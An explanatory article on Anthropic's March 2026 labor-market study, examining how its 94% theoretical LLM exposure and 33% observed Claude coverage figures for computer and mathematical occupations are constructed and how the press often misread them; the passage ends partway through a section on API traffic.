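# The gap between theoretical and actual AI task coverage in Anthropic's March 2026 labor study

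## What the March 2026 study found

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compares how much paid work in the US could be sped up by large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude) with how much of that work people already do with them. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure was 94%, while the measure of what people actually do with Claude was 33%.

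Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the study by two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, on March 5, 2026. Three days later, according to TechInformed, the company corrected a chart on hiring that had two labels swapped.

Massenkoff and McCrory wanted a way to track AI's effect on jobs before any damage becomes visible. Past predictions of job losses have a poor record. One prominent attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad flagged about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. Economists still disagree, years later, about how many jobs industrial robots and trade with China eliminated. The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic was easy to see in the unemployment figures because it came within weeks. AI's effect may be more gradual, as the internet's was, and could then be hard to separate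 from the effects of trade policy or an ordinary downturn. So the two economists rank occupations by their exposure to AI now, and check whether workers in the most exposed occupations fare worse than those in the least exposed. They have found no systematic rise in unemployment so far, and only tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

Massenkoff and McCrory designed the measure behind the 33% figure to warn of displacement. It gives more weight to the kinds of AI use that they think threaten jobs, so the 33% is not a simple count of who uses AI.

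### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists break jobs into tasks because asking whether AI can do a whole job is rarely useful. Most jobs mix work that an LLM does well with work that it cannot do at all. When Anthropic began publishing data on Claude use, it also justified studying tasks on the grounds that different jobs share them. Designers, photographers, security screeners and radiologists all have to recognize visual patterns, so a technology that does this well affects all four occupations.

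The split also matters for pay. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research into technological change, which found that once a technology performs a task, the labor market tends to value that task less and complementary tasks more. The same software can therefore hurt one worker and help another, depending on the tasks each does.

"Exposure" usually means how much of a job AI could affect or already affects. It doesn't indicate whether the worker gains or loses. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of teachers, who count as less exposed than people who can do their entire job remotely, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. In an invented example, a teacher works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them grading, 6 preparing worksheets and 26 with pupils and parents. If an LLM could speed up the grading and the worksheets,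 14 hours, or 35% of the week, are exposed in theory. If teachers in practice use AI only for grading, actual use covers 8 hours, or 20% of the week.

### Where the numbers come from

Massenkoff and McCrory combined three sources. The list of tasks comes from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that breaks around 800 occupations into tasks. *Analyzing Job Automation and Augmentation* (Pasricha, 2025) puts the total at about 20,000 tasks. The theoretical figure comes from theoretical exposure (β), a 2023 rating by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors that scores each task by whether an LLM could at least halve the time it takes. The figure for actual use comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring reports and datasets that sort Claude use by work task.

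The Index began in February 2025. For the first edition, according to Pasricha, Anthropic used Clio, its automated analysis tool, to match user requests in about one million Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. Anthropic's public dataset page lists four more releases up to March 2026, each with newer data. The September 2025 release was the first to include API traffic, meaning use of Claude by other companies' software. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the week-long samples of earlier reports with continuous daily sampling and added a user survey.

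In the March study, Massenkoff and McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. An occupation scores higher when more of its feasible tasks appear often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Anthropic also tracks how people use Claude for each task, and the measure gives more weight to automated use, where a person hands over the task with little further input, than to augmentative use, where the person works with Claude by iterating, checking or learning. This score, expressed as a percentage, is the occupation's coverage.

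Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the 33% coverage figure from Claude use in August and November 2025. The theoretical rating reflects LLMs as they were in early 2023.

### The chart of 22 occupational groups

Most of the attention went to the study's radar chart, which has a spoke for each of 22 groups of occupations. The official US job classification has 23 major groups, but Anthropic's data leave out the military, according to the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. A blue area on the chart marks theoretical exposure and a red area marks coverage. To calculate the values for each group, Massenkoff and McCrory first averaged the tasks within each occupation, weighted by the share of time workers spend on them, then averaged the occupations in the group, weighted by employment.

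The study's text gives only three of the chart's values: 94% theoretical exposure and 33% coverage for computer and mathematical work, and 90% theoretical exposure for office and administrative work. *How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) gives theoretical figures for all 22 groups and coverage for seven. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures. The gap is theoretical exposure minus coverage.

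| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure (%) | Coverage (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Coverage as a share of theoretical exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3 | 33 (Yanatma: 35.8) | 61 (58.5) | 35 (38) |
| Office and administrative | 90 | 34.3 | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| Business and finance | 94.3 | 28.4 | 65.9 | 30.1 |
| Sales | 62 | 26.9 | 35.1 | 43.4 |
| Legal | 89 | 20.4 | 68.6 | 22.9 |
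| Arts and media | 83.7 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 22.9 |
| Education and library | 61.7 | 18.2 | 43.5 | 29.5 |

Yanatma does not explain why the two values for computer and mathematical coverage, 35.8% and 33%, differ. Computer and mathematical work leads the chart at 35.8% but falls just behind office work at 33%. The 33% figure is safer to use because Massenkoff and McCrory give it in their own text.

The widely cited figures of 94% theoretical exposure and 33% actual coverage are for computer occupations, where people use Claude unusually heavily. The gap is wider in business and finance, arts and media, and law, and wider still in architecture and engineering. Theoretical exposure there is 84.8%, and by Yanatma's calculation coverage is only 5% of that, or about 4%, which leaves a gap of about 80 percentage points. Anyone who treats computer work as typical of white-collar occupations will overestimate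 how much of the feasible work in other fields appeared in Claude's traffic.

The theoretical figures for the remaining groups fall steeply, from 91.3% for management to 77% for life and social sciences, 59.9% for healthcare practitioners, 50.5% for social services, 31.6% for protective services and 28.5% for healthcare support. Eight groups are below 20%: production, installation and repair, personal care, construction, food preparation and serving, agriculture, transportation and grounds maintenance, which is lowest at 3.9%. Yanatma describes that last figure as a share of jobs, but it is a share of the work within those jobs.

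The chart's design makes actual coverage, shown in red, look smaller relative to theoretical exposure, shown in blue, than it is. On a radar chart, area grows with the square of the values, so a group whose coverage is a third of its theoretical exposure fills only about a ninth of the blue area. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports that Peter Walker, head of insights at Carta, redrew the data as a bar chart and remarked that most radar charts ought to be bar charts. The bar chart gives a fairer impression, but the gap is still large.

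### A third of what?

Press accounts often misstated what the 33% is a share of. Angelo wrote that LLMs could handle 94% of computer and math workers' tasks and that Claude covers 33% of "those tasks", and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* uses the same wording. Read literally, this means 33% of the tasks LLMs could handle, but Massenkoff and McCrory wrote that Claude covers 33% of all tasks in the group.

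If both scores were simple shares of time, an LLM could speed up 94 of every 100 hours of computer and mathematical work, and Claude would cover 33. This is a simplification, because both scores give some tasks half weight. Of the other 67 hours, 61 are feasible but uncovered and 6 are not feasible. Claude therefore covers 33/94, or about 35%, of the feasible hours. Misreading the 33% as a share of the feasible hours would give only 31 covered hours.

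The error is only two hours in a hundred because nearly all the work in this group is feasible. In sales, coverage is 26.9% of all the work and 43% of the feasible work. Someone who mistook the 26.9% for a share of the feasible work would conclude that Claude covers about 17% of what salespeople do, which is ten points too low. The choice of base also changes the ranking, with sales fourth in the table by coverage and first by coverage as a share of theoretical exposure.

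Massenkoff and McCrory's chart and their figure of 33% both use all of a group's tasks as the base. It is understandable to mistake the base for only the tasks that LLMs could speed up, because they introduce their measure by asking which of those tasks already see automated use at work.

### From programmers to dishwashers

Most of the variation in coverage doesn't show in averages for whole groups. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 74.5%, which the study rounds to 75%. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%. Yanatma lists the next three as medical record specialists (66.7%), market research analysts and marketing specialists (64.8%), and sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing who sell non-technical products (62.8%).

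These occupations get their scores for different reasons. Programmers rank first because people use Claude heavily for coding. The main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in API traffic, which suggests that companies are building Claude into their own support software. For data entry keyers, much of the score comes from one task, reading source documents and entering their contents, which Massenkoff and McCrory found to be heavily automated.

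Programmers have 75% coverage, while the computer and math group they belong to averages 33%. Because the average weights each occupation by its number of workers, a large share of the group's workers must be in occupations with coverage well below a third. A headline about "computer and math jobs" therefore fits both programmers and many of their colleagues poorly.

At the other end, 30% of workers are in occupations with zero coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. An occupation scores zero when its tasks appear in the Claude data too rarely to reach the minimum usage the study requires to count a task as covered. Angelo describes these occupations as needing a physical presence no LLM can replicate, which fairly describes most of the work but isn't what the score measures. Food preparation and serving, the group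 that includes cooks and dishwashers, has a theoretical exposure of 16.9%, so an LLM could feasibly help with some of that work.

Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the quarter of workers with the highest AI task coverage with the 30% who had none. The high-coverage workers earned 47% more on average and were 16 percentage points more likely to be female. Among them, 17.4% held graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the workers with zero coverage.

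### The prediction that the gap will close

Massenkoff and McCrory predict that, as AI improves and more people use it, "the red area will grow to cover the blue" in their chart. They do not expect it to grow further, because many tasks lie outside the blue area, such as pruning trees and representing clients in court.

Across the first four Economic Index reports, 97% of Claude use fell on tasks that Eloundou and her co-authors had rated as feasible, and 68% on tasks that an LLM could speed up without added software. This finding fits the forecast and suggests that the 2023 rating is a good guide to where people use Claude. The rating is much weaker evidence that people will come to use Claude for every feasible task. The Decoder points out that many feasible tasks see hardly any use.

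The forecast gives no date or rate of growth, and the chart shows a single point in time. Massenkoff and McCrory list several things that may hold back use, including model limits, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a human to check the result, but they do not show that each of these will go away. Angelo nonetheless summarizes their view as a projection that the lag is temporary. Anthropic was more careful in the June 2026 edition of the Index, where it called theoretical exposure an upper bound on what is possible. Coverage could settle well below that bound if people find some feasible tasks not worth doing with AI.

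The most direct way to test the forecast is to measure coverage again by the same method and see whether it has risen, and in which groups. Massenkoff and McCrory say they will update their figures as new usage data arrive. Their data cover only Claude, though, so coverage could rise because Claude won customers from its competitors as well as because people did more work with AI. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data from outside Anthropic.

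## How the theoretical figure is made

The 94% is based on ratings from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated 19,265 O*NET tasks by whether an LLM could at least halve the time they take. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at the University of Pennsylvania. Each score is a judgment about a short written description, such as "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems," and not the result of timing an LLM on the task.

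### The halved-time test

The raters had to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop, any software the task already involved, and OpenAI's most powerful LLM. This imagined LLM read and wrote only text. It could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year unless the worker typed it in. When the rating began, ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 models.

Eloundou and colleagues counted a time saving only if the work was of equal quality, meaning that whoever received it would not notice, or not care, that an LLM had helped.

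The raters then chose a label:

- **Direct exposure (E1), which scores 1:** the LLM alone could halve the time. Translating a text and summarizing a medium-length document both qualify.
- **Exposure through added software (E2), which scores 0.5:** the LLM alone would fall short, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would halve the time, for example by searching a company's files or looking up recent facts.
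- **No exposure (E0), which scores 0:** neither would halve the time. Tasks that depend heavily on dealing with people in person also belong here.

A further label covered tasks that need image tools, and the researchers merged it with E2.

A 50% time saving is a demanding cutoff. A task that an LLM could shorten by 40% scores zero, the same as a task it can't speed up at all, such as mopping a floor. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it because raters could interpret it easily. They also suspected that real savings would be smaller than the raters' estimates, and set a high cutoff to allow for that.

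### Some rated tasks

The instructions to raters included worked examples. The inspectors' task of adjusting, cleaning or repairing faulty products gets a 0 because more than half of it must be done by hand. The allergists' task of prescribing medication gets a 0.5 because an LLM can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription and case notes, but a person must make the final decision. The computer scientists' task of applying theory to create new technology gets a 1, on the grounds that an LLM learns the theory in training and the principles fit into a text prompt.

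That last score was high for what a chatbot could do in 2023. The example comes from the computer and mathematical group, which is also the source of the 94% figure.

Similar tasks could get different scores. The task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has a score of 1. Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it, but they think the score is right because an LLM could in theory speed it up. The score for prescribing a drug is halved because it needs a clinician's judgment, and it is hard to see why that need doesn't also lower the score for authorizing a refill.

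The standard for a 0.5 was low. Negotiating contracts qualified because each side could write down its position and have an LLM resolve the dispute, although the instructions note that many people would first have to accept new tools. Booking a restaurant table also qualified, even though booking websites already automate it and, according to the instructions, it is unclear what an LLM would add. Both scores depend on whether someone could build the software, regardless of demand for it.

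### Who did the rating

People and GPT-4 each rated the tasks. The human raters were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew what LLMs could do, but they came from a narrow range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues warn that this may have biased their judgments about unfamiliar work.

The human raters mostly rated 2,087 broader activities that O*NET links to tasks, rather than the tasks themselves, usually without knowing which occupations were involved. For example, the activity "executing sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing checks at a counter and an online merchant emailing a confirmation, so both received the same label. The researchers collected extra labels where the ratings disagreed badly.

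GPT-4 rated each task alongside the occupation it belongs to. The researchers adjusted the wording of its instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of human labels, so its agreement with people is not fully independent confirmation of those ratings.

People and GPT-4 agreed on the β score for only 66% of tasks. They agreed more often, on 81% of tasks, about whether a task deserved a 1, meaning that an LLM alone could speed it up. But people gave a 1 to only 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%, and two raters assigning 1s at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of tasks, because most tasks don't get a 1. People and GPT-4 mostly gave 1s to different tasks. The 81% figure implies that both gave a 1 to only about 5% of tasks, a third of the tasks that people had given a 1.

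The two sources agreed much better on whether a task had any exposure at all, matching on 82% of tasks when chance would give about 50%. Averaging over an occupation's tasks also evens out many of the errors, and the two sources' occupation scores match fairly well. A single task's score is therefore much less reliable than an occupation's average.

Some of the disagreements suggest why people might not use AI for a feasible task. The raters tended to disagree about work where many people would have to change their habits, where rules or norms call for human judgment, or where older technology already does the job.

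### From tasks to occupations

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three measures for each occupation. Alpha (α) is the share of tasks that an LLM alone could speed up. Beta (β) adds the tasks that also need extra software, at half weight because someone has to invest in the software first. Zeta (ζ) adds those tasks at full weight.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. Two score 1, five score 0.5 and three score 0. Its α is 20%, its ζ is 70%, and its β is 20% plus half of 50%, or 45%. The reported figure could therefore be 20% or 70% for the same ratings, depending on the measure.

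| Measure | What it counts | Average occupation, rated by people (%) | Average occupation, rated by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Tasks an LLM alone could speed up | 14 | 14 |
| β | The same, plus tasks needing software at half weight | 30 | 34 |
| ζ | The same, plus tasks needing software at full weight | 46 | 55 |

The best-known results of 2023 use β. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The results depended heavily on the measure. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but as much as 49% did when added software was included.

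Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, unlike in earlier work on machine learning. Jobs that rely on programming and writing scored high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking scored low. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, roofers' helpers and motorcycle mechanics, neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. These findings describe what people thought LLMs could do in 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would use them.

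### What is the 94%?

Massenkoff and McCrory present the 94% for computer and mathematical work as β in their text, but their chart caption describes the same values as the share of job tasks that LLMs could theoretically perform. That description sounds like ζ, which counts a task fully even if it needs added software.

The numbers make β an unlikely reading. Let x be the share of working time in tasks that score 1, and assume that every other task scores 0.5. For an average β of 94%,

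x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.94,

which gives x = 0.88. If any tasks score 0, x has to be higher still. So a text-only LLM with a 2,000-word limit, and no other software, would have to halve the time for at least 88% of computer and mathematical work.

The original ratings are far lower than this. By the human ratings, the highest β of any occupation is 84.4%, for survey researchers, so no group of occupations could average 94%. GPT-4 gave some higher scores, which are more usefully compared by α, the share of tasks that score 1. By GPT-4's ratings, mathematicians have an α of 100% and blockchain engineers 94.1%. Both occupations belong to the computer and mathematical group, but few people work in either. Proofreaders, who rank fifth overall, are at 90.9%. For the group to average 88%, nearly every large computer occupation would have to score just below the top five.

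A second check uses the theoretical figures Yanatma lists for all 22 groups on the chart, which average about 50% when each group counts equally. In the 2023 ratings, the average occupation had a β of 30% to 34% and a ζ of 46% to 55%, so the chart's figures look much more like ζ.

Neither check is conclusive. Massenkoff and McCrory weighted tasks by working time and occupations by employment, while these 2023 averages count every occupation equally. The different weights could change the values, though probably not by this much. Recomputing the chart from the task-level scores would settle the question, which the main text of the March study leaves open. Until then, the better reading is that 94% of computer and mathematical work is in tasks that score 0.5 or 1.

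On this reading, the group's true average β could be from 47%, if all of those tasks score 0.5, to 94%, if all of them score 1. At the lower end, the gap to the 33% coverage would be only 14 percentage points. Massenkoff and McCrory list the use of 0, 0.5 and 1 as a judgment call in building their coverage measure, and report that other choices barely change how jobs rank. That is reassuring about the order of occupations but not about the size of the values, which could all double without changing the ranking.

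### Faster work is not automated work

Whichever measure the chart shows, a high score does not mean a worker could leave the task to the LLM. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them.

A separate scale for automation measures how much of a task an AI could complete at high quality. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses that scale to estimate how exposed each group of occupations is. The table shows these estimates beside the theoretical figures from the March 2026 chart.

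| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure on the chart (%) | Exposure to automation, Penn Wharton (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3 | 62.6 |
| Business and finance | 94.3 | 68.4 |
| Management | 91.3 | 49.9 |
| Office and administrative | 90 | 75.5 |
| Legal | 89 | 47.5 |
| Sales | 62 | 60.1 |
| Education and library | 61.7 | 29.5 |

Exposure falls by almost half for legal work and management when the measure changes from whether AI could speed up the work to whether it could automate it. Office work becomes more exposed than computer work, while sales hardly changes. The 94% for computer work is the share AI could speed up, not the share it could take over.

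Estimates based on the same automation ratings can differ twofold because economists convert the ratings into numbers differently. Penn Wharton Budget Model treats a task as unexposed if AI could do less than half of it, counts the 50–90% band as 70%, and estimates that 40% of US labor income is exposed. The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same ratings and estimated about half that, mainly because he left out the 50–90% band.

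### What experiments found

Experiments with real workers can test whether AI can realistically halve the time a task takes. Penn Wharton Budget Model collected several, all using early generative AI tools. Three measured speed and found gains of 25% for consultants using GPT-4, 40% for people doing basic professional writing with ChatGPT and 56% for programmers writing JavaScript with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Even if all three figures are reductions in the time taken, only the programmers reached the 2023 cutoff of 50%.

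Customer service allows a closer comparison, because one example of added software in the 2023 instructions is a tool that suggests live replies to agents. In a study, agents working with a generative AI assistant completed 14% more tasks, whereas halving the time per task would have let them complete 100% more.

These experiments support the researchers' own suspicion that the raters' estimates were too high, but they do not refute the ratings. An assistant can halve the time an agent spends on part of the work and still raise total output only a little, and today's systems can do far more than the ones in the experiments. Penn Wharton Budget Model bases its projections on average labor cost savings of about 25% with current tools, rising to 40% over the coming decades.

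### Replacing opinion with evidence

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that a score used to guide policy should rest on outside evidence that others can inspect, and that researchers should renew it regularly. When they used the usual method of asking an LLM for labels without giving it any evidence, more than 20% of the labels changed after they adjusted only the setting that controls how random its answers are.

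For the 2023 scores, Eloundou and colleagues collected human ratings as well as the model's and treated the human ratings as their primary results, so the critics are wrong to describe the scores as the output of a single proprietary model. Their broader complaint still holds, because the human raters also worked without systematic evidence.

Mouchel and colleagues built a replacement to show that it could be done. They collected over 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, along with 19,000 academic abstracts, and had a program pick out the passages relevant to each task. Three openly available LLMs then rated 18,796 tasks using those passages and O*NET's survey data on working conditions, such as how much a job depends on face-to-face contact. They also updated the hypothetical AI to a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software by itself.

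With evidence provided, changing the randomness setting altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels. More tasks scored 0 than in 2023, and fewer needed added software or image tools. Even in computer and mathematical work, exposure was lower than in both the 2023 scores and new ratings made without evidence.

The new evidence-based labels are more stable but not necessarily more accurate, because a rater can be consistently wrong. Five people compared 200 pairs of conflicting labels, and the majority preferred the new label in 70% of cases. However, all five were authors or members of the research group, and none took part as an expert in the occupations concerned.

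Mouchel and colleagues also cite the new scores' closer match to Claude use as evidence in their favor, and they read the large gap between the 2023 scores and actual use as a sign of inflated ratings. This is the weakest part of their case, because a measure of what people could do with AI should exceed what they already do while adoption is incomplete. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that usage data can badly understate what AI can do in fields that are slow to adopt it. News coverage can also understate what AI can do in obscure occupations, because few reporters write about its use there.

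Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, address a different flaw, that many O*NET tasks combine several activities. They split the tasks into about 16,000 simpler activities and sorted 13,275 existing AI applications by the activity each one helps with. They found that 92% of the applications fell under just 6.8% of the activities, nearly all of them involving creating, changing or passing on information. "Authorize" was among the activities with no applications.

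This helps explain the puzzle of the drug refills. The task combines authorizing a refill, for which Cai and colleagues found no AI products, with passing information to a pharmacy, which belongs to one of the busiest categories, yet both parts are covered by a single score of 1. Still, a directory of applications is evidence of what developers expect to sell, and AI may be able to do an activity well even if no product exists for it.

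### How the 2023 scores have aged

The limits raters had to assume in 2023 no longer hold. Current systems can read long documents, look up recent facts and work with images, so many tasks that once needed added software should now score 1 instead of 0.5. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the rating would benefit from an update.

If the chart shows the share of work that scores 0.5 or 1, however, this change would not affect it. The blue area would grow only if tasks moved up from 0. Some surely would, now that AI systems can carry out a series of steps on a computer without help. Others might drop to 0, since the evidence-based re-rating produced more zeros than the original rating.

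The raters gave physical tasks a 0 because an LLM has no body, which is still correct for LLMs. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, and that robots and LLMs together could do about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time. Robots are cost-competitive with human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks. The low theoretical figures for construction or farming on the March chart therefore reflect the limits of LLMs, not of AI in general.

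The jobs have also changed, and O*NET's task lists can lag behind what employers want because it surveys each occupation only about every five years. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used an LLM to extract and rate the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, and 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs.

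AI cannot be the whole explanation, since exposure peaked before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Job advertisements also may not match what new employees end up doing. But if employers are rewriting jobs, a fixed score for each occupation will become less accurate over time, even if the AI stays the same.

The 94% figure for computer and mathematical work can be at most six points too low, however much AI has improved since 2023. It could be much more than six points too high if the raters were too optimistic about added software, or if employers have moved people toward work that AI speeds up less.

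## How the observed figure is made

The 33% coverage of computer and mathematical work comes from two one-week samples of Claude use in 2025. Massenkoff and McCrory counted how often each O*NET task appeared in them, left out chats that were not for work, and gave a task a score above zero only if enough use remained. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that 1,354 of the 17,992 tasks in the published file, or 7.5%, scored above zero.

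### Two weeks of Claude use

The first sample runs from August 4 to 11, 2025, and the second from November 13 to 20. Each observation is either a conversation in the Claude app or a piece of API traffic. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, report 1,909,132 observations for August, split almost evenly between the app and the API. The November sample was probably about as large. A task needs 100 observations to count as covered, and Mouchel and colleagues put that threshold at about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies about four million observations across both samples.

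The August sample is worldwide, although the study is about US jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory do not mention removing users outside the US, and Anthropic publishes country breakdowns only for the app, not for API traffic. The coverage figure for a US occupation therefore probably includes work that people did in India, Japan or the UK, which are among the countries that use Claude most.

Nineteen days after the study came out, Anthropic (2026) published *Learning curves*, which covers a newer sample from February 2026.

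### From a conversation to a task

Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts and assign each conversation to an O*NET task based on its content, regardless of the user's occupation. If a marketing manager asks Claude to repair a broken script, the conversation counts toward a programmer's task.

This matters most for coding. The most common task in November was modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6% of app conversations and about a tenth of API traffic. Some of those requests surely came from people who are not programmers. The 75% coverage figure for computer programmers therefore describes the tasks on their O*NET list, regardless of who did them. The sorting also contains errors, which only a comparison with other data can reveal.

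O*NET lists many nearly identical tasks, and a conversation could match any of them, so Massenkoff and McCrory split the count among such tasks. If three of these tasks have 240 observations between them, each gets 80 and none counts as covered. With 360, each gets 120 and all three count as covered. Without the split, one task might get the whole count by accident and the others nothing. Some tasks closely resemble heavily used ones but are too rare to have appeared in the samples, and the two economists list the treatment of these tasks among their judgment calls.

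The next step removes conversations that were not for work. Claude labels each one as work, personal use or coursework. Education tasks made up 15% of conversations in the app in November, and much of that was help with coursework. Without this filter, students' homework would raise the observed coverage for teachers.

The filter has two weak points. First, Anthropic introduced the work label with the November data, and Steele and Cruz note that the public August data lack it. Massenkoff and McCrory must have labeled the August chats separately or estimated their work share another way. Second, the formula that Mouchel and colleagues give applies the filter only to the app, so all API traffic counts as work, even when it comes from homework-help software.

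### The coverage formula

Steele and Cruz report the rule for scoring a task as follows:

- The score is 0 if the task has less than about 0.0025% of traffic (roughly 100 observations) or a β below 0.5.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share of its use.

Mouchel and colleagues give the same rule in full notation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) cites the study's methodological appendix for the same three parts: a usage threshold, a feasibility requirement and extra weight for automated use.

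No task can score between 0 and 0.5. A task with 99 observations scores 0, and with one more it scores at least 0.5, even if nobody automates any of it. Whether a task reaches 100 observations therefore usually affects its score more than how people use Claude for it.

Once a task reaches the threshold, further use doesn't increase its coverage. Correcting software errors makes up 6% of conversations in the app, 2,400 times the threshold share, but it counts as covered in the same way as a task with exactly 100 observations. The March formula also counts a failed attempt as much as a successful one, although in January 2026 Anthropic had calculated a different measure of job exposure that took Claude's success rate into account.

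### What the usage threshold leaves out

The August data give an idea of how many tasks fall short. Steele and Cruz group the tasks by how often they appeared that week, before any filter for work use:

| Number of tasks | Average observations per task in the August week |
|---|---|
| 643 | 1,829 |
| 828 | 103 |
| 739 | 29 |
| 220 | 16 |
| 15,229 | 0 |

A threshold of 100 observations over two weeks is 50 a week. Most of the 959 tasks averaging 29 or 16 observations would fall below it if usage in November was similar to August. Those 959 tasks make up about 40% of the tasks for which anyone used Claude, but less than 2% of the use.

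The threshold is useful because, with only a handful of observations, a few sorting mistakes could make an unused task look used, and the automated share would be mostly noise. Mouchel and colleagues describe it as a safeguard for both privacy and reliability.

The 100-observation threshold is harder for small occupations to meet. A task that a million people do can reach it if a tiny fraction of them use Claude for the task, but a task that only 2,000 specialists do may never reach it, even if most of them use Claude every week. This affects the scores of rare occupations more than group averages, in which those occupations have little weight.

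As long as samples stay the same size, the threshold also works as a share of traffic, so coverage rises only when a task's share of the total grows. If everyone used Claude ten times as much for the same mix of tasks, a sample of four million would look the same and coverage would not rise. Anthropic has since begun sampling at a higher rate, and a count of 100 is easier to reach in a larger sample, so anyone repeating the calculation on newer data should use the 0.0025% share instead.

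### The feasibility filter

The second condition is that the 2023 raters judged the task feasible for an LLM, with or without added software. About 44% of tasks fail this test, according to Steele and Cruz. These tasks score 0 no matter how often people use Claude for them, but they accounted for only 3% of Claude use.

Mouchel and colleagues point out that observed coverage depends partly on the theoretical rating that researchers then compare it with. By construction, an occupation's coverage can never exceed the share of its work that scored 0.5 or 1 in 2023, so only the size of the gap between them is a finding.

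A β of 0.5 is enough for a task to count as feasible, and it does not limit the coverage score. A task that needed added software in 2023 can score a full 1 for coverage if companies now automate it with Claude. Among feasible tasks, the 2023 rating barely predicts which ones people use Claude for. When Mouchel and colleagues compared covered tasks with uncovered ones that were also feasible, the covered task had the higher rating only 54% of the time, counting ties as half, against the 50% expected by chance.

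### The drug-refill task

The drug-refill task passes the feasibility filter because its β is 1, but it fails the usage threshold because Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it, so it scores 0. The time workers spend on it still counts in their occupation's total, which lowers the occupation's coverage.

"Never saw" means the task did not appear in Anthropic's data. Mouchel and colleagues list explanations for a zero other than a real absence of AI use, including slow adoption, use on other platforms and use too rare to appear. A clinic might handle refills with software built on another company's model. Or a worker might ask Claude to write up a patient's medication history, and the sorting might assign the request to a different task, such as documenting patients' medical histories, a critical care nurse's task with high coverage.

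Like drug refills, most feasible tasks score 0 for coverage. In a test sample of 1,863 feasible tasks, only 257 (14%) had a positive score. Some of the zeros seem to reflect generous feasibility ratings more than untapped potential. Announcing flight delays and explaining a blood draw to a patient both received a feasibility rating of 1 in 2023, but a flight attendant or phlebotomist has to say the words in person. The coverage formula gives these tasks the same 0 as drug refills.

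### Automated and augmentative use

For tasks that meet both conditions, the score depends on how people work with Claude. Claude sorts each conversation into one of five patterns, which Steele and Cruz describe:

| Pattern | What happens | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user assigns a task and Claude completes it | Automated |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task with small corrections from the user | Automated |
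| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | Augmentative |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Augmentative |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check or edit finished work | Augmentative |

Typical tasks differ by pattern. Anthropic found that words such as "create" and "draft" were prominent in directive use, "edit" and "rewrite" in task iteration, and "explain" in learning.

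The patterns describe only what happens in the conversation. If someone asks for a draft in one message and then spends an hour rewriting it by hand, the request is directive and counts as automated. Going back and forth with Claude for five minutes and sending the result unchanged counts as augmentation, although Claude may have done more of the work.

In November, 45% of conversations in the app were automated and 52% were augmentative. In August, automated use was slightly ahead, at 49%. Steele and Cruz arrive at a lower figure for August, about 40%, at least partly because they count unclassified conversations as augmentative. Shifts of this size hardly affect coverage. If a task appears only in chats and its automated share falls by four percentage points, its score drops by 0.02.

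### Why API traffic raises customer service scores

The formula treats all API traffic as automated. In the version Mouchel and colleagues give, the automated share of a task is

(automated work chats + API observations) ÷ (all work chats + API observations).

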